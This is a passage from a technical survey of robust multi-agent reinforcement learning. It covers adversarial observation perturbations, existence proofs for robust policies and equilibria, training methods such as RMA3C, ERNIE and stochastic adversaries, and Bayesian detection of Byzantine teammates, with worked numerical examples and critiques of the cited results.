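with the sum over starting states s. Since one adversary policy is worst from every state, the designer can take the minimum after averaging instead of before. The problem then becomes a single maximin problem:

max over π, min over χ, of Σ b₀(s) V(s; π, χ)

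A robust agent policy exists in every SAMG with finitely many states and actions. The proof has four steps:

1. The expected reward at any one step is a sum of products of policy probabilities, so it changes continuously as the policies change.
2. Discounting limits the contribution of later steps. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 1,000 steps adds less than 0.005. The full return is therefore also continuous.
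3. The worst case over adversary policies is still continuous in π, because the set of adversary policies is closed and bounded.
4. The set of team policies is also closed and bounded, and a continuous function on such a set reaches its maximum.

The table compares five policies for the two-agent Left-Right game when the true side is Left with probability 0.7. In the last two, the agents ignore their readings and either share one fair coin toss or each toss their own fair coin.

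| Team policy | Worst case from Left | Worst case from Right | Average with Left at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the readings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always Left | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Always Right | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| One shared coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two separate coins | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The worst-case values from Left and Right still add up to at most 1, so the best a team can do is get 1 from the likelier side and 0 from the other. No policy therefore averages more than 0.7, and always going Left is a robust agent policy.

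This team fails every episode that begins in Right. That may be acceptable if only the long-run average matters, but not if Right stands for a rare emergency. The choice also depends on b₀ being accurate. If the true side is Left only 40% of the time in deployment, this team scores 0.4, while a team that always goes Right scores 0.6.

A designer who cannot accept a score of 0 from any starting state could maximise the lowest worst-case value instead of the average. Agents that act on a shared coin flip then achieve the best possible result, 0.5 from each side. The SAMG does not allow this because its agents must draw their actions independently, and separate coin flips guarantee only 0.25. On real robots, a shared random seed loaded before the episode would be enough, as long as the attacker cannot read it.

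### Robust equilibrium and its conditions

He, Han and colleagues (2023), all six of whom also worked on the SAMG, reach a more favourable conclusion about equilibria in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*. Their model is the Markov game with state perturbation adversaries (MG-SPA). The adversary of agent i chooses an action bᵢ, and a perturbation function f turns the true state s into a false state f(s, bᵢ), which must lie within a distance ε of s. Each agent may have its own reward function, and its adversary receives the negative of that reward.

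Their solution is a robust equilibrium, which satisfies the same pair of inequalities from every state as the robust total Nash equilibrium. He and colleagues prefer it to a maximin solution because the maximin has no clear meaning when agents want different things. They accept that the maximin is natural for a team with one shared reward. Yet their theorem that a robust equilibrium exists applies only to shared rewards. With a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1, it has five conditions:

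1. Rewards are bounded.
2. The sets of states, agent actions and adversary actions are finite.
3. The transition and reward functions do not change over time.
4. For each fixed state s, the function f(s, ·) is a bijection: different adversary actions give different false states, and every permitted false state results from some action.
5. All agents share one reward function.

The fourth condition is much weaker than a requirement that every deterministic adversary be a permutation of the states. Suppose the adversary in the Left-Right game has two actions, "leave" and "flip". The condition holds because the two actions give different readings in each state. But an adversary who leaves the reading alone in Left and flips it in Right always shows Left, which is not a permutation. Han and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as an equilibrium that exists when the adversaries' policies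 are one-to-one mappings, and He and colleagues similarly say that the condition makes any deterministic adversary a permutation of the states.

Read literally, the fourth condition excludes almost no adversary, since one can usually name each action after the false state it produces. The theorem is then too strong, because the one-agent Left-Right game satisfies all five conditions but has no single equilibrium that holds from every state.

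The proof fails where it combines the states. For each true state, He and colleagues build a separate game in which an adversary picks the false state and the agents respond, and solve for its equilibrium. Whatever the agent sees, its solution is to go Left in the game for Left and Right in the game for Right. The resulting optimal value is 1 from both states. The proof then treats the two solutions as one policy, but an agent that cannot tell the states apart cannot follow that policy.

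Limiting the adversary to permutations does not make the theorem hold either. In the one-agent game, the adversary could still leave both states alone or swap them. With these two policies it can produce either reading in either state, so the earlier proof still applies. An equilibrium is certain to exist if the permutation is fixed and the agents can learn it, because the SAMG is then an ordinary Markov game with renamed states.

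That is a severe restriction. If the adversary may show any of k states in any true state, it has kᵏ deterministic policies, of which k! are permutations. That is two of four policies for k = 2, 120 of 3,125 for k = 5, and about one in 2,800 for k = 10. The excluded policies destroy information because they show the same state for several true states. Common faults, such as a distance sensor that reads ten metres for everything further away, also break the condition.

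A team can still have a robust equilibrium without any such restriction. In a two-player game much like the repeated game above, He et al. find one in which both players toss fair coins and the value is 50. A designer has to check whether one exists game by game, and should also compute the worst case when all adversaries act together.

An equilibrium generally exists if the players compare plans by their average value over starting states, rather than their value from each state. Suppose an episode has a fixed number of steps, the team can use a shared random draw to choose among complete plans, and the adversaries act as one player. Each side has finitely many deterministic plans, so von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixtures of them. The team's equilibrium mixture is also its maximin solution. In the Left-Right game with Left at 0.7, there is an equilibrium in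 which the team always goes Left and the adversary always shows Left, with a value of 0.7.

### Memory and beliefs

In the definitions so far, an agent acts only on its latest observation. He and colleagues also consider policies that use the latest h observations, against adversaries that use the latest h true states. They extend their existence theorem to this case. The one-agent Left-Right game is still a counterexample, because it ends before the agent has any history to use.

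Memory did help in their experiments. They trained teams in five particle-world tasks with the same algorithm, once with only the current observation and once also with the previous three. The teams with memory earned more on average in all five tasks. In the landmark task, the mean episode reward was −208.19 with memory and −210.41 without, a difference of about 1%. In a communication task, it was −52.83 with memory and −54.75 without.

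However, a longer history is not necessarily more informative against a worst-case adversary. If the true side in the Left-Right game stays the same and the adversary can falsify every reading, it can show Left every time, whichever side is correct, and the agents learn nothing. But if each agent gets three readings before choosing and the adversary can falsify only one of them, the majority is always right, so a team that remembers all three scores 1. A team that uses only the last reading can still score 0.

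The reward can also serve as a reliable signal. Suppose the team plays ten rounds with the same true side, and both agents see the reward after each round. They go Left in the first round and switch to Right for good if they score 0. Their worst-case total is 10 if the true side is Left and 9 if it is Right, compared with 10 and 0 for a team that always goes Left. A team that tries Right first gets 9 and 10, so still no policy is best from both states, but a wrong first choice now loses only one point instead of ten.

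An agent in a partially observable problem usually summarises its history as a belief, a probability for each possible state. It updates the belief with Bayes' rule, and for this it needs to know how likely each observation is in each state. In the SAMG, that likelihood is χ(ρ | s), the adversary's policy, which the agent does not know. A wrong guess can be worse than no belief at all. Suppose an agent considers both sides equally likely at first and assumes that each reading flips independently with probability 0.1. After three Left readings, its belief in Left is

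0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³) ≈ 0.999

An adversary who always flips the readings can therefore make the agent almost certain of the wrong side. If the agent instead assumes an adversary who always shows Left, it learns nothing from the readings, and its belief in Left stays at the starting value of 0.7. It then goes Left, as the robust agent policy does.

An agent that tracks the set of possible states, rather than their probabilities, can avoid guessing the adversary's policy. In an example from He and colleagues, an agent must pass an obstacle. It draws a region around the obstacle's observed position, large enough to contain the true one, and plans a path around the whole region. Remembering earlier readings can shrink such a region. Suppose robot B reads robot A's position as 2.3 metres with an error of at most 0.3, so A is between 2.0 and 2.6. A then moves exactly one metre to the right, which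 puts it between 3.0 and 3.6. If B's next reading is 3.1, A must also be between 2.8 and 3.4, so only the positions from 3.0 to 3.4 remain.

This method never excludes the true state as long as the error limit and the model of A's movement are correct. But an adversary can keep the region from shrinking by adding 0.3 metres to every reading. The readings then agree perfectly with A's movement, so the region stays 0.6 metres wide however long B watches.

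Memory also makes the worst case harder to compute. The adversary's best choice depends on what the agents remember, so the states of its MDP must include their memories. With two true states and two agents that each remember three earlier readings, the MDP grows from 2 states to 128.

In a team, an accurate belief about the state is not enough, because each agent must also predict what its partner will do. That depends on what the partner has observed, which may be false in a different way. With A at 2.0 metres and B at 2.2, an error of 0.3 can leave both robots unsure which of them is further left, and they may reach different conclusions. If a rule set before the episode always sends A to the landmark at 0 and B to the one at 5, they don't need to compare positions. When A is at 2.2 and B at 2.0, this rule adds 0.4 metres to their combined travel, which is far less than the Left-Right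 team's loss from ignoring its observations. The extra travel grows with the distance between the robots, so the team could use the fixed rule only when they are close together. Both robots would then have to agree on when they are close, and false observations could mislead them again near that threshold.

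## Training agents against corrupted observations

Designers can train a team to approximate a robust agent policy in several ways. They can add random noise to the observations during training, which takes the least computation. With a few extra gradient computations per update, they can instead penalise the policy when its output changes in response to observation changes within the attack budget. Training an adversary alongside the team takes the most computation. Any of these methods can make the team perform worse on clean observations.

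### The price of a smoother policy

Suppose an agent reads a number x and picks action A with probability sigmoid(k(x − 0.5)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The constant k sets how sharply that probability changes around x = 0.5. The true reading is 0.55, A is the right choice, and an adversary can shift the reading by up to 0.1.

With k = 40, the agent picks A with probability 0.88 on the true reading and 0.12 after the adversary lowers that reading to 0.45. With k = 4, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. The smoother agent loses little under attack, mainly because it picks A only slightly more than half the time even on the true reading.

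The loss is larger in a team. If two such agents must both pick A, the sharp pair succeeds with probability 0.78 on clean readings and 0.01 under attack, compared with 0.30 and 0.20 for the smooth pair. The smooth pair does better on average only if the adversary attacks in more than about 72% of episodes.

The trade-off disappears further from the boundary. At x = 0.8, the sharp agent picks A almost every time, even if the adversary shows it 0.7. The smooth agent picks A with probability 0.77 on the true reading and 0.69 under attack, so it is worse in both cases. A good training method should therefore make the policy less sensitive only where a permitted shift would change the action.

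### Random noise in training

Training with noisy observations maximises the average return over a fixed noise distribution. It changes only the learning algorithm's inputs, so the extra computation is negligible.

However, noise does not necessarily produce a smoother policy. Suppose x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, A is right whenever x is above 0.5, and the noise is symmetric. The best response is still to pick A exactly when the noisy reading is above 0.5, so the policy switches abruptly at that point. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and is cut off at 0.1, this agent misjudges a true value of 0.55 about 14% of the time. An adversary with the same limit of 0.1 can cause that error every time.

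Heavy noise early in training can also prevent a team from learning the task at all. Agrawal and colleagues therefore raise the noise in steps. They train without noise until the team succeeds, then increase the noise's standard deviation by a fixed amount and train again. To save time, they test the team at higher noise levels and skip those it can already handle. They applied this method to three particle-world tasks, including the landmark task, where an episode succeeds if the agents occupy every landmark. The method also handles two kinds of noise at once, such as noise in observations and actions.

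### A penalty within the attack budget

The next method adds a term to the training loss:

loss(θ) = L(θ) + λ E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D( π(· | o), π(· | o + δ) ) ]

L is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, θ stands for the network's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D measures the difference between two probability distributions over actions. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical. Each update has three steps:

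1. For each observation o in the batch, use PGD to search for the change δ that most alters the action probabilities.
2. Compute D at that δ.
3. Update the weights to reduce the ordinary loss and the penalty together.

The search needs several passes through the policy network but no extra episodes. In the sigmoid example, the KL penalty at x = 0.55 is 1.52 for the sharp agent and 0.02 for the smooth one. At x = 0.8 it is about 0.0003 for the sharp agent and 0.015 for the smooth one. The penalty therefore discourages a sharp response only near the boundary.

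Mean-field methods, which simplify large teams by letting each agent respond to the average action of its neighbours, can use the same idea. *RoMFAC* (2022) adds an action loss, which measures how differently an agent acts on clean and perturbed states, and includes a proof that this loss converges. Convergence does not bound the team's worst-case value, because the loss may settle above 0 and a small change in one action can still greatly reduce the team's return.

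Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, give a bound on the loss in value. Their method, ERNIE, penalises changes in each agent's policy. Call a policy L-smooth if its action probabilities, with the changes summed over all actions, change by at most L times the change in the state it is shown. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and every perturbation is at most ε, the value of an L-smooth policy changes by at most

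2Lε / (1 − γ)²

This bound holds even if the environment is not smooth, but it is often too loose to use. The sigmoid agent has L = k/2, so L = 2 for k = 4. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the bound is then 160, although no two values in such a task can differ by more than 40. The bound is informative only if k is below 1, and an agent with k that small picks A with probability at most 0.62, even at x = 1. In a team, the changes in the agents' policies add up, so L can grow in proportion to the number of agents.

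Bukharin and colleagues also prove that a smooth environment always has a smooth policy close to the optimum. They construct this policy with a softmax, which makes actions with higher Q values more likely, and extend the result to teams by treating the joint action as a single action. The extended result applies to a central controller, but it doesn't establish that a decentralised team has such a policy. For example, if two robots earn 1 for choosing different landmarks and 0 otherwise, the softmax makes the two good combinations equally likely and the bad ones less likely. Robots that draw their actions independently cannot reproduce this distribution.

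The penalty can also make training unstable, because a small change in the attacker's δ may cause a large change in the policy. ERNIE addresses this by treating the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and anticipates the follower's response. The policy is the leader and the perturbation is the follower. An ordinary update treats δ as fixed, whereas the leader's gradient of the penalty R also accounts for how δ depends on the weights:

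dR/dθ = ∂R/∂θ + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∂R/∂δ

The algorithm must differentiate through the search for δ to compute the second term, so each update takes more computation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) also uses the Stackelberg form, with an adversary that gets stronger in steps.

Bukharin and colleagues tested ERNIE on traffic-light control and particle worlds, with noisy observations, altered dynamics and malicious actions. For malicious actions, they used a second penalty, which applies when changes in some agents' actions change the team's Q function. They report that ERNIE made existing algorithms more robust without making them less efficient.

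### An adversary that learns with the team

A penalty on changes in action probabilities applies whether or not those changes harm the team. It is also computed one step at a time, so it can miss an attack that leads the team into a bad position over many steps. A learned adversary can find such attacks because it trains on the team's return.

Han and colleagues designed RMA3C to approximate the robust agent policy of their SAMG. Each agent has a policy network and an adversary network, and a central critic estimates Q(s, a) from the true state and joint action. Training repeats these steps:

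1. Each adversary reads the true state and outputs a shift, which the algorithm cuts back to the permitted limit.
2. Each agent acts on its shifted state. The algorithm stores the true state, the joint action, the reward and the next true state.
3. The critic's estimate for the stored state and action moves towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the joint action that the agents would take next under perturbation.
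4. The agents' weights move in the direction that raises the expected return, and the adversaries' weights move in the direction that lowers it.

The fourth step is gradient descent-ascent. In RMA3C, the learning rate is 0.01 for the agents and 0.001 for the adversaries. The maximin objective evaluates each team policy against that policy's own worst adversary, so the adversaries would ideally learn faster than the agents, not slower. A slow-learning adversary may still be targeting weaknesses the team has already corrected.

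The main experiments used particle worlds with an ℓ∞ limit of 1.0, which is large because agents and landmarks in the standard version start at coordinates between −1 and 1. Han and colleagues compared RMA3C with MADDPG, MAPPO and M3DDPG, a variant of MADDPG that trains each agent against worst-case actions by the others. The table gives mean episode rewards in tests on the three-agent landmark task and a two-agent exchange task. In the exchange task, each agent knows its partner's target but not its own, so the agents must communicate.

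| Team | Landmarks: clean | Random noise | Learned adversary | Exchange: clean | Random noise | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −389 | −488 | −538 | −45.8 | −55.8 | −71.7 |
| M3DDPG | −391 | −479 | −516 | −39.6 | −54.4 | −70.7 |
| MAPPO | −382 | −524 | −572 | −37.6 | −86.5 | −109.3 |
| RMA3C | not given | −390 | −401 | not given | −46.2 | −50.2 |

Han and colleagues say that RMA3C earned "up to 58.46%" more reward than the baselines. The figure comes from the last 1,000 training episodes of the exchange task, against the adversary that RMA3C had trained. RMA3C averaged −47.02 there, and MAPPO, the weakest baseline, averaged −113.19. The improvement over M3DDPG, the strongest baseline, was 38%. With six agents in the landmark task, RMA3C scored −3,079 and MAPPO −3,122, a difference of about 1.4%.

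These results may overstate robustness because every team faced the adversary from RMA3C's own training run. RMA3C had already adapted to that adversary, so its score may be well above its worst-case value. The baselines may also do worse against adversaries trained against them. A fairer test would freeze each team and train a new adversary against it.

Second, the adversary may not explain the whole improvement. MADDPG averaged −506 at the end of training with random noise in the landmark task, while RMA3C averaged −390 in tests with random noise. Training on that noise should have given MADDPG the advantage. RMA3C also takes 20 optimiser steps per update, and a run without its adversary would show how much of the gain comes from the rest of the algorithm. The missing clean scores matter less in the landmark task, because RMA3C's score under random noise is close to MAPPO's clean score.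 In the exchange task, it is less clear how much clean performance RMA3C gives up for robustness.

### RMAQ and RMAAC

He and colleagues developed two algorithms for their MG-SPA. RMAQ stores a value in a table for every combination of true state s, joint agent action a and joint adversary action b. After each step it updates one entry:

q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) q(s, a, b) + α[ r + γ v(s′) ]

Here α is the learning rate and v(s′) is the equilibrium value of the game between agents and adversaries in the next state, computed from the current table. The algorithm must therefore solve a small game at every update.

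He and colleagues prove that the table converges to the optimal values. As in ordinary tabular Q-learning, every combination must keep recurring, and the learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. An equilibrium must also exist at each update to supply v(s′). Visiting every combination repeatedly soon becomes impractical. With 100 states and three agents, each with five actions and its own adversary with five choices, the table has more than 1.5 million entries.

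RMAQ converged to the optimal values in a two-player game, but even when the values are correct, there may be no policy that achieves them. In the one-agent Left-Right game, for example, no single policy achieves the optimal value of 1 from both sides.

RMAAC replaces the table with neural networks to handle larger tasks. The agents follow a policy gradient that increases their return, and the adversaries follow one that reduces it. He and colleagues report that RMAAC outperformed several standard and robust methods in particle worlds with perturbed states. RMAQ's convergence proof does not extend to these networks.

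### Adversaries that choose actions first

An adversary that chooses every entry of every agent's observation has to search a large space. With five agents and 100 entries each, it must output 500 numbers at every step. In the single-agent method ATLA, from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, the adversary directly outputs a perturbation of the agent's observation and learns alongside the agent. In ATLA's experiments, agents with memory were more robust than agents without it.

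*Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks* (2023) adapts ATLA to teams and also tests PA-AD, which splits the adversary into two parts. A director network learns which actions would most reduce the team's return, and a gradient method then searches for false observations that make the agents take those actions. With five agents, the director chooses only five actions per step.

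A learned adversary may settle on one favourite attack, and the team may then learn to resist only that attack. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary*, address this with a director that chooses at random. It maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ( −rₜ + αHₜ ) ]

where Hₜ is the entropy of its choice at step t, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is, and α sets how much entropy counts. Suppose one attack costs the team 0.50 and another costs it 0.45. A director that only minimises reward always uses the first. With α = 0.1, the best stochastic director uses the first 62% of the time and the second 38%, so the team trains against both.

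A second network, the generator, produces the false observations. Its loss measures the gap between the change it causes in the agents' policies and the change the director specified. Zhou and colleagues prove that the director converges to a global optimum, but the objective being optimized includes the entropy term. In the example, the team loses 0.48 on average against the stochastic director, slightly less than against the worst attack. The proof does not show that the team's own training converges.

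Zhou and colleagues tested the method on StarCraft II and driving tasks. They report that their teams withstood several kinds of perturbation, performed well when there was no perturbation, and outperformed earlier methods. The results support training on a variety of attacks, although StarCraft II battles are weak evidence about tasks with more hidden information.

### Combining adversarial training with smoothing

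*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) combines several of these methods. Four agents that share a policy network have 64 steps to reach their own goals on an 8 × 8 grid with random obstacles. Each agent sees a 5 × 5 window with three channels, which mark obstacles, other agents and the direction of its goal. Every entry is 0 or 1, and an attacker can change each one by up to ε, as long as the result stays between 0 and 1.

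The first method, Adv-PPO, works as follows:

1. Collect episodes with clean observations.
2. Replace about 30% of the observations in each batch with attacked ones, using ε = 0.15. The attacks target a frozen copy of an ordinary PPO policy.
3. Compute the PPO loss. Add one penalty for the worst change in the policy within ε, which five PGD steps approximate, and a second for the change under small uniform noise.
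4. Update the policy. The worst-case penalty is off for the first 5% of training and then rises gradually, so that the agents can learn the task first.
5. Every four iterations, test the policy under attack, and keep the version with the best attacked score.

Ahmed freezes the copy because an attacker that tracked the current policy ruined training. The policy's entropy fell below 0.2 nats within a few iterations. With five actions, an agent at that entropy picks one action roughly 96% of the time, so it almost stops exploring.

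The second method fine-tunes the Adv-PPO policy with a term from MACER, a training method for image classifiers. MACER increases the certified radius, the size of observation change within which a smoothed policy provably keeps its action. For each observation, Ahmed draws four copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.10 and estimates p₁, the share of copies on which the policy keeps its clean action, and p₂, the share for the most common alternative. The added loss is

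max( 0, 0.20 − (σ/2)( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It applies only if the clean action is also the most common one under noise. Because a small change in the weights usually leaves these counts unchanged, an implementation needs a smooth substitute, such as average action probabilities, to obtain a useful gradient.

Training became unstable when Ahmed added this loss to the others in one update. He therefore makes the ordinary Adv-PPO update first and then takes a separate step on this loss with a weight of 0.05. A weight of 0.30 or more made the entropy collapse, because the policy can reduce the loss by giving one action almost all the probability, whatever the observation. A larger entropy bonus counteracts this.

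Ahmed tested the policies under 21 attack settings, with 30 episodes each. The settings included one-step gradient attacks, PGD and several kinds of sensor noise. He later repeated PGD from five random starting points. The table gives the percentage of agents that reached their goals.

| Training | Clean | Mean of 21 settings | Worst setting | PGD, five starts, ε = 0.20 | PGD, five starts, ε = 0.30 |
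|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 72.5 | 42.5 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 79.2 | 68.3 |
| Adv-PPO + MACER | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 75.8 |

Both methods improved robustness with little or no loss in clean performance, but the jump from 2.5% to 77.5% calls for caution. Ahmed attributes the 2.5% to a single gradient step at ε = 0.20. PGD with ten steps and five starts is normally a stronger attack, yet it left PPO at 72.5% at the same ε. Either PGD worked poorly here or the 2.5% came from a different setting. Under five-start PGD, the full method gained 10 percentage points at ε = 0.20 and 33 at ε = 0.30.

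The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of MACER. The fine-tuned policy received 50,000 extra training steps, more attacked observations and a larger entropy bonus. The same fine-tuning without the MACER term would be a better control. The fine-tuned policy's scores are averages over three fine-tuning runs, all starting from a single Adv-PPO policy.

Rounding each entry to the nearer of 0 and 1 is a much simpler defence that would also stop the bounded attacks in this task, since every true entry is 0 or 1 and rounding removes any change smaller than 0.5. It would not help with continuous readings such as positions, or with sensor noise that turns a 0 into a 1. Ahmed deliberately excludes processing between sensor and policy, so his results are about training methods rather than the best protection for this grid.

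### How training goes wrong

Gradient descent-ascent can cycle instead of converging, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. The one-agent Left-Right game shows how. The agent follows its reading with probability p and otherwise does the opposite, while the adversary flips the reading with probability q. With u = 2p − 1 and v = 2q − 1, the expected score is (1 − uv)/2, and simultaneous gradient steps have the form

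u ← u − 0.1v and v ← v + 0.1u

Each step increases u² + v² by 1%, so the agent and the adversary spiral away from the balance at u = v = 0. Eventually, the agent follows its reading, the adversary starts flipping it, the agent learns to do the opposite, and the adversary stops flipping. This makes the return rise and fall during training without settling. A designer can also save adversaries throughout the run and test the final team against all of them. If an early adversary does more harm than the latest one, the team has lost an earlier defence.

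An attack that is too weak is harder to notice because the scores look good. Gradient attacks can fail against an extremely sharp policy. With k = 4,000 in the sigmoid example, the probability of A at x = 0.55 is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to exactly 0. PGD then has no direction to follow, although a shift of 0.1 would reverse the choice. If PGD starts from a random point within the limit, it has a 25% chance of landing below 0.5 and finding the attack. With five starts, the chance is 76%. Low entropy with good scores under PGD is therefore a warning sign, and the tester should try more starts, a learned adversary and attacks that need no gradient.

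The opposite problem is an over-cautious team, which barely responds to its observations and so performs worse when they are uncorrupted. This can happen when the corruption allowed in training is larger than any error the real sensors can make. A tester can detect it by replacing the agents' observations with ones from unrelated episodes and checking whether the return hardly changes.

A policy can score well on measures of smoothness and still perform poorly. Ahmed also tried training a smoothed copy of an Adv-PPO policy on episodes that the original had collected. The copy had the largest average certified radius in the study, 0.207, compared with 0.141 for the fine-tuned policy, but only 57.5% of its agents reached their goals on clean observations. Ahmed attributes this to the copy reaching states that the original had never visited and that its training data therefore did not cover.

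When the adversary controls agents' actions, adversarial training in cooperative tasks can teach a team to work against itself. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, by Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, describes how this training can reward agents for blocking the task, which stops further learning. An observation adversary cannot block the task directly, but one that is too strong early in training can keep the team from ever earning a reward. Gradually increasing the noise or penalty strength reduces this risk.

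Training that works against one kind of corruption may not protect agents against others. *SAJA* (2025) perturbs both states and actions in particle worlds. Its combined attack overcame versions of ATLA and PA-AD, which train against false states, and M3DDPG, which trains against harmful actions.

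## Inferring which partner is Byzantine

A Byzantine partner's actions affect the team, so the other agents often have evidence about who is hostile. If a partner repeatedly refuses to help, an agent can stop relying on that partner and keep working with the rest. Without this evidence, the agent must use the same policy for loyal and hostile partners, even though they may require different responses.

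### A game with hidden types

Li, Guo and colleagues treat the problem as a Bayesian game, in which players are uncertain about one another's types. Their Bayesian adversarial robust Dec-POMDP (BARDec-POMDP) combines the hidden types and replaced actions of their threat model with a prior p(θ), the probability of each combination of types before the episode starts. All agents act at the same time, so the attacker cannot see the loyal agents' choices first.

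At most one agent is Byzantine, so a team of N agents has N + 1 possible type combinations. The loyal agents' policies can respond to earlier events in the episode, but they are not trained further during the attack. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary partially observable problem, and a most harmful attacker policy always exists.

It is unclear where the types come from, because Li, Guo and colleagues describe them as random but also let the attacker choose which agent to control. A prior can describe how often hardware fails, but not the choice of an attacker who knows the team and will pick the most damaging agent every time.

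### Acting on the prior or on the history

Let V_θ(s) be the team's value from state s when the types are θ. In an ex ante equilibrium, the agents weight the types by the prior, whatever has happened so far:

max over π of Σ p(θ) min over π̂ of V_θ(s)

In an ex interim equilibrium, they use the belief p(θ | h), which each agent forms from its history h by Bayes' rule:

max over π of Σ p(θ | h) min over π̂ of V_θ(s)

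The minimum is inside the sum because the attacker knows the types. Li, Guo and colleagues classify as ex ante the earlier defences that treat every partner as potentially hostile.

The two-agent repeated game from the discussion of observation attacks shows why the belief is useful. In each of 100 rounds, the team earns 1 for matching actions in one state and for different actions in the other. Two loyal agents with a fixed plan earn 100. If B is Byzantine and A follows the plan, B can predict A's action and reduce the total to 0. A can guarantee 50 on average by choosing its action by a fair coin toss each round, but two loyal agents who both do this also average only 50.

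Suppose B is Byzantine with probability 0.1. If A ignores what B does, following the plan is better than tossing coins, and the team averages 90. But the next state reveals what B did, so A can follow the plan until B first deviates and toss coins from then on. The team still earns 100 with a loyal B. A Byzantine B does the most harm by deviating at once, in which case the team earns 0 in the first round and an average total of 49.5 over the other 99. The overall average rises to about 95.

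The advantage depends on how Li, Guo and colleagues define the ex ante equilibrium. An agent that plans a whole episode using only the prior can still include the rule "toss coins if B deviates" in its plan. The ex ante agents in their definition cannot benefit from such a rule because they return to the prior after every history.

The coin tosses also show why an equilibrium may need random policies. If the attacker can predict a loyal agent's action, it can choose the worst reply. To prove that both equilibria exist, Li, Guo and colleagues allow random policies and use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem:

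1. Treat the attacker as an uncertain part of the transition function. The loyal agents then play a game with uncertain dynamics, for which earlier results are available.
2. Show that the worst-case value changes continuously with the policies and the belief.
3. Show that any mixture of two best responses is also a best response. This makes each agent's set of best responses convex.
4. Apply Kakutani's theorem, which then guarantees a set of policies that are all best responses to one another.

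The ex ante proof is the same, except that the belief stays at the prior. The ex interim proof has a gap, because it takes the belief as given. In an equilibrium, the belief must follow from the attacker's policy, and Bayes' rule is undefined after a history that this policy makes impossible.

### Updating the belief

Suppose agent A repeatedly asks partner B to help lift an item. B is Byzantine with probability 0.1. A loyal partner helps with probability 0.9, and a Byzantine one with probability 0.2. After one refusal, A's belief that B is Byzantine is

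(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.47

A second refusal raises the probability that B is Byzantine to 0.88. Each refusal multiplies the odds by 8, and each act of help divides them by 4.5.

A can use this belief to decide whether to keep asking. Suppose a joint lift earns 1 if B helps and 0 otherwise, while working alone always earns 0.5. The probability that B will help starts at 0.83, so A should ask. After one refusal it falls to 0.57, and A should ask again. After two it falls to 0.29, and A should work alone.

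A Byzantine partner who helps with probability 0.8 is much harder to identify. Even if A knows this probability, two refusals raise its belief that the partner is Byzantine to only 0.31. A needs roughly 120 interactions on average to become 95% sure, compared with four or five for the partner who helps with probability 0.2. If every interaction matters equally, this delay does little harm, because a partner can avoid detection for that long only by helping most of the time.

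The calculation also requires A to know how a Byzantine partner behaves. Suppose A assumes that such a partner helps with probability 0.2. If the Byzantine partner actually helps more than about 58% of the time, A becomes almost certain over a long episode that the partner is loyal.

### Short episodes and patient attackers

Li, Guo and colleagues claim that the ex interim policy weakly dominates the ex ante policy as time goes to infinity, meaning that it does at least as well for every type. They argue that the belief converges to the true types, after which the ex interim agents choose the best policy for those types. They assume a finite number of types, each with a prior probability above 0.

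In a short episode, A may have little time to use its belief about B. With three interactions and a Byzantine partner who helps with probability 0.2, A can benefit only by working alone in the third interaction after B has refused twice. This raises the expected total from 0.60 to 0.79 if B is Byzantine. Averaged over both types, the total rises by only 0.016, from 2.49 to about 2.51. Discounting also makes later gains less valuable. At a discount factor of 0.95, which Li, Guo and colleagues use in StarCraft, the first 50 steps account for 92% of the weight.

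The belief may not converge, because Bayes' rule can distinguish two types only if they behave differently. Suppose a Byzantine B helps with probability 0.9, just as a loyal partner would, until one decisive lift at the end. If A knows that attackers may do this, its belief that B is Byzantine stays at the prior of 0.1 until that lift.

If A has the wrong model of the attacker, using the history can be worse than ignoring it. Suppose A still assumes that a Byzantine partner helps with probability 0.2. After B helps nine times and refuses once, A puts the chance that B is Byzantine at about one in a million. In the final lift, A can earn 0.85 alone or 1 with B's help. A relies on B and earns 0 if B is Byzantine, or 0.81 on average over both types. An agent that ignores the history, keeps its belief that B is Byzantine at 0.1, and expects a Byzantine partner to refuse would work alone and earn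 0.85. A long record of good behaviour is weak evidence when most of the reward depends on one moment.

### EIR-MAPPO

To compute values for the ex interim equilibrium, Li, Guo and colleagues extend the ordinary Q update to include the belief b. They call the result the robust Harsanyi–Bellman equation, after John Harsanyi, who introduced this way of analysing games with hidden types:

Q(s, ā, b) = R(s, ā) + γ max over π, min over π̂ of Σ T(s, ā, s′) p(θ | h′) π̄(ā′ | h′, b′, θ) Q(s′, ā′, b′)

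The sum runs over next states s′, types θ and next joint actions ā′. Under π̄, loyal agents follow π and the Byzantine agent follows π̂. The update takes the reward for the current action, revises the belief to b′ and averages the future value over the types. For example, if the next state is worth 1 with a loyal partner and 0.2 with a Byzantine one, a belief of 0.47 that the partner is Byzantine gives an average of 0.62.

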